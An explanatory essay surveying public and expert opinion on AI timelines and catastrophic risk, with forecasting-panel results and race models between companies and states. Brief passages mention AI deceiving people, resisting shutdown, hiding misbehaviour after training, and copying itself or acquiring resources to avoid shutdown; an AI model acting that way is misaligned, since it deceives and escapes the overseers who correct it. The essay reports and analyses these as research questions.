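Most adults who aren't concerned about human survival probably still support safety standards for AI companies, and the Quinnipiac figures come close to proving it without any cross-tabulation. In that poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, while 14% opposed the idea or had no opinion. If all of that 14% came from the 25% who weren't concerned about human survival, 11% of adults would still be unconcerned and support the standards. That is 44% of the unconcerned group, the lowest share the figures allow.

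The same calculation gives a higher minimum for a vaguer proposal. Since 91% of respondents called it important for the US to establish guardrails for AI, at least 64% of the unconcerned must have agreed. The minimum for slowing or stopping development is only 8%, so almost all of the unconcerned might oppose it.

A German survey supports the same split between wanting rules and wanting strict ones. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each question is a point and an arrow joins two questions when the answer to one helps to predict the answer to the other. Software finds the arrows that best fit the data, within limits the researchers set (for instance, opinions about AI can't affect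 a person's age). They could then calculate how much of the variation in one answer is explained by another.

Whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity accounted for essentially none of the variation in support for legal requirements, and fear that AI will become uncontrollable accounted for 0.4%. There wasn't much variation to explain, because nine in ten people were in favour, optimists included. Even among people who thought the European Union's planned AI rules were too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements.

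Fear mattered a great deal to how strict people wanted the rules to be. Among those who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% said the EU's rules weren't strict enough. Among those who strongly disagreed, 17% did. (Only 23% of respondents had heard of these rules, yet 92% gave an opinion on them, so these answers may reflect a general mood more than a view of the law.)

Cremaschi and colleagues also built separate networks for people who saw risk and people who saw opportunity, putting those who saw both into each. In the risk group, support for legal requirements depended on people's views of the EU rules and on which party they intended to vote for. In the opportunity group, the link to voting disappeared, and the researchers concluded that optimists judge rules by their content. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because a fifth of all respondents are in both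 groups and the paper describes the opportunity group's support inconsistently. In one place it describes that support as depending on views of the EU rules, and elsewhere as disconnected from everything.

American data show how much worry about AI matters to support for a slowdown or a ban. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 1,099 adults from the 2023 AIMS survey. They averaged four items into a perceived-risk score, covering human extinction and harm to the respondent, people in the US and future generations. They made similar scores for support for slowing AI down and for banning advanced AI. All the scores ran from 1 to 7. They then predicted the policy scores in three steps.

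1. Demographics, politics and exposure to AI explained 6–8% of the variation in support.
2. Adding trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself raised this to 20–28%.
3. Adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

With other factors held constant, people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation (1.6 points) higher scored about three-quarters of a point higher on support for slowing AI down and about a point higher on support for bans. Support for both policies rose with trust in government and fell with trust in AI.

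We can use the paper's averages and correlations to estimate how unworried people view these policies. Someone one standard deviation below average on perceived risk, who on the whole somewhat disagrees that AI is dangerous, has a predicted score of about 3.9 for slowing AI down and 3.7 for bans, where 4 is neutral. The average respondent scored 4.8 and 4.7. So we would expect fairly unworried people to be close to neutral on these policies, and only people who reject every kind of harm to oppose them firmly.

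The risk score measures belief in catastrophic risk poorly, however. Extinction is only one of its four items, so someone who expects AI soon and thinks catastrophe unlikely would still get a high score if they expected AI to hurt workers and future generations. The model also has no timeline variable, so it can't show whether expecting AI soon adds to a person's support for a ban.

The best evidence from outside the US and Germany comes from an experiment that also included those two countries. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each respondent chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national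 or international. Because these features were assigned at random, any difference in how often people chose proposals with a given feature must be an effect of that feature.

People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, roughly 56% of the time against 44%. The proposals' other two features affected choices about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. It was weakest in India and China, and in China it could have been due to chance.

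Respondents generally liked regulation of almost any design. When they rated proposals one at a time, even the less popular kinds scored above the middle of the scale. But these proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, so a preference for safety might come from fear of unfair dismissal or wrongful arrest rather than fear of extinction.

People who aren't worried about catastrophe probably support rules mainly because they dislike other things about AI. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that concern about jobs was especially strong among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. In the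 October poll, protecting workers ranked about as high as keeping AI under human control.

These figures describe the public as a whole, so using them to explain the views of the unworried minority is an inference. Some of that minority may instead support safety standards because they think the standards will work, which is also why they aren't worried.

### How many people hold the soon-and-safe view?

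Nobody has published a count. The share of people who reject catastrophic risk sets a maximum, but that share depends heavily on how rejection is defined.

| Survey | Who counts as rejecting the risk | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Not concerned at all that AI could threaten human survival | 11% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Not so concerned, or not concerned at all | 25% |
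| Public First in six countries, September 2026, from Irtafax | See a very low risk, or none, that AI destroys humanity | 22–33% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Do not agree that AI is likely to cause extinction | 52% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Do not call extinction from AI likely | 73% |

The last two rows count too many people, because they include those who are unsure and those who see a 30% chance of extinction. The top row may count too few, since a person can be slightly concerned about a risk they put at one in a million. About a quarter of American adults seems a reasonable ceiling, at least for the autumn of 2026, when the subject was heavily covered in the news.

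Based on these polls, the share of Americans who expect transformative AI soon and aren't worried about it could be as low as zero. To estimate the share, rather than just its upper limit, we'd need to know how many of the unworried expect transformative AI soon. If worry and timelines were unrelated, the AIMS medians would suggest roughly half, which would put the group at about one American in eight. But nobody has checked whether they are unrelated, and the estimate also relies on a 2023 survey that never defined its terms. It shows only that the group could be a substantial minority, though far from a majority.

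One survey describes people who may resemble the group. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, covered 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It asked when expert-level and superhuman AI would arrive, and how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm without proper safeguards. The published results don't compare answers to the two questions, but they do describe the people who were "bought in", meaning that they wanted development to go ahead through normal business or as fast as possible. These people made up 17% of adults for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI, though the summary at the front puts the first figure at just under one in ten without explaining the difference.

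About two-thirds of the bought-in were men. They were younger than average, leaned Republican, and were more likely to work in technology, to use AI daily and to claim advanced knowledge of it. They thought technology companies should decide how to develop AI.

These people were labelled by what they want, so they don't necessarily expect superhuman AI soon or consider it safe. Some may expect it late or never. Among everyone who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 36% thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 23% of all adults. Others in the group may think the risk is real but worth taking.

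Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI, and expecting AI and fearing it seem to go together in the results. Among high scorers, 86% thought somebody would develop expert-level AI and 67% thought significant harm very likely without safeguards, compared with 59% and 30% of low scorers. If individuals who expect AI sooner are also more likely to fear it, the share who expect it soon and consider it safe would be smaller than the one-in-eight guess. But the test's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so a high score partly meant accepting alarming claims about AI.

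The Sentience Institute's raw AIMS data, which is online, may allow a better estimate without a new survey. If the same respondents answered the questions about timing and extinction, anyone could count how many expected superintelligence within five years and disagreed that extinction was likely. The undefined terms would still be a problem, and the answers would predate the warnings of 2026.

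## What AI researchers and forecasters expect and fear

Members of the public often answer questions about advanced AI without having thought about it before. AI researchers and practised forecasters have usually thought about it more, and several studies cover both their expectations and their fears. These studies reveal several quite different reasons for giving a low estimate of the risk, but they don't count the respondents who expect advanced AI soon and think it safe.

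### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who study or build AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

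Field then found two clusters of answers that went together. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field grouped statements rather than respondents, linking two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance, so the survey has no figure for how many researchers hold the tool view.

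People who held the tool view tended to prefer "shorter AGI timelines", but this doesn't mean they held the soon-and-safe view. Field asked when we *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", and didn't ask when respondents expected it. People who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AI off an average of 3.4, against 1.8 among those who never wanted it. It isn't surprising that people who think they can turn AI off want AGI sooner.

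Many people who think catastrophic risks are overstated may also expect AGI late. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. If the two groups overlapped as much as possible, only about 1% of the sample would call the risks overstated without also calling AGI too distant. If the two answers were unrelated, about 25% would. Field reports that the answer about distance correlated strongly with other beliefs, which suggests a figure well below 25%. Even those who call the risks overstated but don't call AGI too distant could include people who expect it in forty years and think that is soon enough to worry about.

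Many respondents who thought the risks overstated still wanted technical researchers to be concerned about them. Since 77% of all respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, or nearly half of those who thought the risks overstated. They may simply have found the loudest warnings excessive.

The answers also differed by profession:

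| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
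| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were the most worried about AI and the most confident that existing methods can reach AGI, so the two views went together across professions. People in industry were the most likely to see AI as a tool but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

The groups are tiny, however. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated these statements. The averages for industry fit a group of 14. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme where Field did the survey. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else on whether the risks are overstated is too large to dismiss as noise, but the gap between academics and industry could easily be noise.

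### Do sceptics lack the arguments?

Field also asked how well people knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Another was scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

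Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be partly right, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it and people who are already frightened may read a lot about it. Safety researchers also contribute to the pattern, because their job requires them to know the terms and may also be why they are worried. The link is often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning.

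A better test is to give people an argument and see whether they change their minds, and Field tried this too. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again afterwards:

- the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about AI's objectives;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mainly about other technologies;
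- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future with very powerful AI;
- a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentions neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison.

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. The passages had similar effects, though respondents found Russell's the most plausible. One reader complained that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and another dismissed the idea that a certain amount of growth over a certain number of years must lead to human-level intelligence.

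The test was too small to support Field's view that the result is a sign that the two worldviews are robust. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal. If individual changes of mind varied by around one point on a five-point scale, the difference between two such groups would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the test could have missed a useful effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak treatment for someone who has worked on AI for years.

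### Naming a worry and estimating a risk

In a much larger survey, few AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values) for 4.0%. Malicious use accounted for 10.6%, other misuse for 9.9%, misinformation for 8.8% and jobs for 7.1%. Karanam, a member of the team, gave *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* the subtitle "Our survey suggests not".

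The survey asked people to name a single worry, so it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could give human extinction a 5% chance, which was the median on most versions of the question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and still name misinformation, which is already happening. If every researcher did this, the share naming extinction would be zero. Someone else might give extinction a 1% chance and name it anyway because so much is at stake.

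Similarly, about a quarter of American voters called extinction from AI likely but did not rank AI among their top issues. The categories also obscure some catastrophic fears, because an answer about terrorists using AI to make a plague would count as "malicious use."

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that questions about probability conceal how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are, and they have a point. They list dozens of concerns that a survey about extinction would have missed, including that progress might stall, which was the main worry of 1.0% of researchers. But they go too far in concluding that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, since 51% of the same researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed.

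About 5% of the researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. One person could hold both attitudes, as Bostrom does, but it's more likely that belief in AGI makes a few people very worried and a larger number enthusiastic. Some of the enthusiasts probably expect AGI to come soon and be safe. They can't be identified from the survey, though, because "inevitable" doesn't mean "soon", and O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define AGI.

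### When forecasters expect AGI

The best regular source of AI timeline forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists), about 1,400 members of the American public, and 60 superforecasters, who earned that name by predicting world events unusually well in earlier tournaments.

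The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

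Like the risk estimates, this timeline is conditional. It gives a 50% chance by 2050 if the event happens at all. The chance that it happens at all is 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). By 2065 the overall chance is 60%. If we can combine the medians this way, the typical expert reaches even odds in the late 2050s, not in 2050.

The panel also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of transformative AI, which would be about level 9 or above, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. Someone could therefore think AGI will probably arrive after 2050 and still give transformative AI a one-in-three chance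 by 2040.

Members of the public in LEAP expect slower progress than experts and superforecasters do. They thought AI would not be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time until 2037, while experts said 2030 and superforecasters 2028. This is hard to reconcile with the Sentience Institute's finding that the American public expects superintelligence within about five years. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Sentience Institute did not define its terms, whereas LEAP's questions are about specific achievements.

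All of these groups may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

Some prominent people in AI expect much shorter timelines than the panel. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half. That month the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive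 in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. None of these forecasts uses LEAP's definition, which adds a limit on cost and requires a majority of a mixed panel to agree. Still, the difference in definitions is unlikely to account for a gap of more than twenty years.

### A vote share that became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", and asked its LEAP panel what percentage of panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, and readers have often quoted this result as a timeline, which it is not. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (November 2025) pointed out the difference between the question and the announcement.

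That is like asking what share of the vote a candidate will win. A candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. To see how much it matters here, take someone who gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. They think that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 15% would say "rapid" even if it didn't. The share they should expect is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 21.5%

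This person would report nearly the same figure as the average expert but believe that rapid progress is less than half as likely as that figure suggests. Someone with a very different belief might give the same answer. We can't infer each expert's probability from their answer without knowing what they think of the panel, and some respondents may have misread the question and given a probability anyway.

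The institute accepted the criticism, corrected its report, and agreed that it should have kept the words "best matching", because a world can resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without containing everything in it. Connacher Murphy, who works on the panel, defended that part of the design, saying that the question didn't require AI to achieve every capability on the list and that the panel asks many other questions. It makes sense to ask about votes, because the institute can count them in 2030 and find out who predicted well, whereas no official body will announce whether progress was rapid. But to learn what experts believe, the institute should also ask them directly. The later question about AGI still partly measures how stubborn people expect their colleagues to be, but it is better because it asks for the probability that most of the panel will agree.

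### How much more dangerous is a fast arrival?

A person's overall probability of catastrophe depends on both how fast they expect AI to progress and how dangerous they think it would be at each speed. LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, separates the two by asking people to estimate the risk assuming a given speed of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The survey defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

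The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Everyone answers for the same two scenarios, so their answers can be compared even when they disagree about which one to expect. If these were the only two scenarios, someone who accepts the median figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate the overall risk by 2100 at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). Raising that chance to 80% would raise the estimate to 8.4%. The whole increase comes from the change in their timeline beliefs, because the conditional figures stay the same.

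The 2% includes the risk from AGI that arrives later, since slow progress until 2030 leaves seventy years for it to be developed. The comparison is therefore closer to one between early and late arrival, and it suggests that the typical expert thinks an early arrival is considerably more dangerous. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity. These forecasts don't prove that slowing AI down would reduce the risk fivefold, because a world in which AI progresses slowly may differ in other ways. For instance, the technology may have turned out to be harder than expected.

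The institute also asked all three groups about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Yet the public was less optimistic about AI in general, with 42% expecting it to have a positive effect on the US over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and about 70% of superforecasters. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group even though they gave such an event the highest probability, so they apparently think AI could cause one and still be good overall.

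### Sceptics and worriers compare notes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project that the institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and tried to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

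The participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worrier 31. This changed their forecasts little. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%.

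Rosenberg and colleagues don't put a percentage on the contribution of timelines, but their figures allow a rough answer, which depends heavily on what is supposed to arrive. They first asked about "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median worrier 88%. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, we can divide each group's overall risk by its chance of arrival:

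- sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%
- worriers: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

At this level, timelines explain none of the disagreement. The sceptics were slightly more confident that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and the whole gap comes from how likely each group thought a catastrophe would be if it did.

The two groups disagreed widely, however, about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worriers' median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind software, and that businesses would be slow to adopt new systems. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, while the worriers gave 4%. Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI far exceeds humans in every relevant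 domain as one of the main causes of the disagreement.

That 405-year gap is only partly about timing, though, because the question also measures conditional risk. If AI has as much power over humans as humans have over other species, humans have arguably lost control already. Someone who thinks engineers will keep AI under control should therefore give a very late date, or "never", even if they expect superintelligence next year.

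Over a longer period the two groups looked much more alike. The institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, which included AI halving the human population or making life miserable for most people, as well as extinction:

| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Worriers | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

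Over the whole thousand years, the worriers put the probability of the listed outcomes at about 40% and the sceptics put it at about 30%. Many of the sceptics therefore seem to belong with "late and dangerous" rather than with people who think AI is safe. One said their view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later, and several considered even a 1% risk alarmingly high. The list includes outcomes milder than extinction, so these figures don't show that the groups agree about extinction in the long run. But someone who gives a low figure for this century may still expect serious trouble in the next.

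Events over the next few years seemed unlikely to settle the argument. Participants went through about 250 ideas for questions that would be resolved by 2030, looking for ones that would reduce the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability would narrow it less. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

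Some of the disagreement also extends well beyond AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, reports that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The worriers also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments. The study had 22 hand-picked participants, so we can't tell from it how common either outlook is among experts.

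### Did fear rise as timelines shortened?

If faster development makes AI more dangerous, as the LEAP experts think, shorter timelines should have raised estimates of the risk, but there is surprisingly little sign that they have.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the main forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, assuming such machines exist, was 5% in both surveys. There was no large change in this estimate, but a small one could have gone undetected because each survey used a new sample and people with no precise figure in mind may default to 5%.

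Six of the 11 worriers in the 2023 study lowered their estimates of the risk during the project and none raised them, even though GPT-4 had just come out and AI was advancing quickly. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously, and earlier, than they had expected. An advance that brings advanced AI closer can also make a safe outcome more likely if it frightens people into acting.

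LEAP's experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Among the 264 who answered both times, the average expected impact by 2040 on Silver's scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The panel's first three surveys covered progress, science and adoption, so they provide no earlier catastrophe estimate for comparison. The closest available comparison is the institute's 2022 tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The LEAP experts' 2026 medians, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, are both lower. These were different experts, and the tournament's specialists may have been more worried already, so the lower medians are weak evidence that fear has fallen, though they do count against a large rise.

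People also disagree about whether fast progress would raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The 2023 study asked participants to suppose that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which would be a dramatic sign of transformative AI. Ten of the 22 said this would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Those who would lower their estimate, six of whom were from the worried group, argued that AI can't produce that much growth unless people have learned to control it.

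## Why expecting AI soon without fearing it might raise or lower danger

Someone who expects transformative AI soon but doesn't expect it to be catastrophic might hurry to build it, because they see something to gain and no reason to wait. They might instead prepare for the large change they expect. The evidence on which is more likely is mostly theoretical: a story about how persuasion goes wrong, and mathematical models that assume what people believe instead of measuring it.

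### How a warning could start a race

Karnofsky told the story in January 2023, in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*:

1. A speaker wants a friend to care about AI risk and plans to make two claims: AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes, and building it hastily could be dangerous.
2. The speaker starts with power, because the friend won't care about the danger of something that sounds weak or remote.
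3. Power is easier to understand than danger, so the friend accepts the first claim and not (yet) the second.
4. The friend decides that the right people or countries must get there first, and runs off to help them build AI as fast as possible.

The friend has adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, in which the main question about AI is who builds it first. People who hold it tend to favour more investment in AI at home, faster work at the companies they trust, and a harder line towards rival countries. In the caution frame, AI is a shared hazard, and a rushed race could leave everyone, including the winner, worse off. That is a reason for cooperation between major powers, safety standards, and less money for AI research. Karnofsky finds some truth in both frames but expects people to overrate competition.

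Karnofsky also distrusts vague warnings that AI is dangerous. "Dangerous" suggests "powerful", so a listener may still conclude that their own side had better build it first. Karnofsky thought this especially likely in governments, where people worry a lot about falling behind other countries and much less about dangers to the whole world. A listener who never learned *why* AI might be dangerous may also decide the problem is solved once developers train away the visible misbehaviour, when the AI has only learned to hide it. Karnofsky would rather people explained that AI could turn on those who build it, since that gives even the side that builds it first a reason to go slowly.

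Karnofsky still did not conclude that people should keep quiet about AI risk. He disagreed with those who argue that raising awareness has so far done more harm than good by attracting investment. He reasoned that without those efforts there might be more time left, but almost nobody would be working on the risks.

Karnofsky had seen something like the friend's reaction several times but gave no examples, so we can't check how often it happens or whether those people would have rushed anyway.

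### A simple decision

Some made-up numbers illustrate the friend's reasoning. Suppose a company can rush or wait. Rushing raises its chance of winning a prize worth 1 by 0.2, and adds *x* to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost it 10. The expected gain from rushing is

0.2 × 1 − 10*x*

which is positive only if *x* is below 2%. A manager who believes *x* is 0.1% expects to gain 0.19 and rushes. One who believes it is 5% expects to lose 0.3 and waits. They can agree about everything else, including the date. If the true figure is 5%, the first manager makes a choice that loses 0.3 on average while expecting it to pay.

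The date matters because rushing costs something now and pays only if AI arrives while the head start still counts. Suppose the cost is 0.05. Multiplying the expected gain by the chance of an early arrival and subtracting the cost gives:

| Chance that AI arrives soon | Net gain from rushing if *x* is 0.1% | Net gain from rushing if *x* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| 80% | +0.10 | −0.29 |

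As in Karnofsky's story, a manager who isn't worried about AI waits while it looks distant and rushes once it looks near. A worried manager has even more reason to wait when AI looks near. A short timeline makes the decision matter more, and the manager's belief about danger determines whether they rush or wait.

This argument assumes that the prize goes to whoever is first. Someone who expects AI to spread like electricity may think coming second is nearly as good, in which case the 0.2 shrinks towards zero and there is little reason to rush. The argument also assumes that the person can speed something up, so it applies mainly to people who direct research, money or policy.

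### When a rival will rush anyway

A worried actor may rush too if waiting won't prevent the catastrophe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, describes two countries that each choose a steady or an accelerated pace. One of them will develop AGI first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents the catastrophic risk.

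To match the company's decision, suppose that a country accelerating alone wins 70% of the time, and that first place is worth 1 more than second. An unworried country puts *c* at 0.01 (10 × 0.1%), and a worried one puts it at 0.5 (10 × 5%). Measured from the value of second place, each country expects:

| What happens | Unworried country's payoff | Worried country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both go steadily | 0.50 | 0.50 |
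| It accelerates alone | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| Both accelerate | 0.49 | 0.00 |

Whatever its rival does, the unworried country does better by accelerating. Two unworried countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each follows its own interest and both end up slightly worse off than if they had held back. The worried country prefers a steady pace if its rival also goes steadily (0.50 against 0.20). But if the rival accelerates, the worried country faces the catastrophic risk either way, and holding back only gives up the prize (−0.20 against 0.00). Two worried countries therefore have a coordination problem, in which they can settle on restraint only if each trusts the other.

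Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries see the risk alike, and left differing perceptions to later work. If one country is worried and the other is not, the unworried one may be enough to start a race, because it would accelerate whatever the other did and the worried one would follow. The view that AI will arrive soon and be safe could therefore be dangerous even if it is rare, provided that one of the few people who hold it runs a leading project.

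The worried country follows its rival only because, in this model, a second racer adds no risk. If its own acceleration would add another 5% to the chance of catastrophe, it should still hold back, because the 2% threshold from the company's decision also applies to the risk the country would add beyond what its rival has created.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated version, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. The closer AGI seems, the more its final payoffs outweigh those returns. A near date therefore makes racing more tempting if first place is worth more than the risk, but strengthens the case for restraint if the risk is greater.

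A state can take the danger of superintelligence very seriously and still build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence will lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would lead either to the same loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If the US government considers those two outcomes equally bad, it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. By the same logic, it would stop if a treaty cut the chance of China building to 5%.

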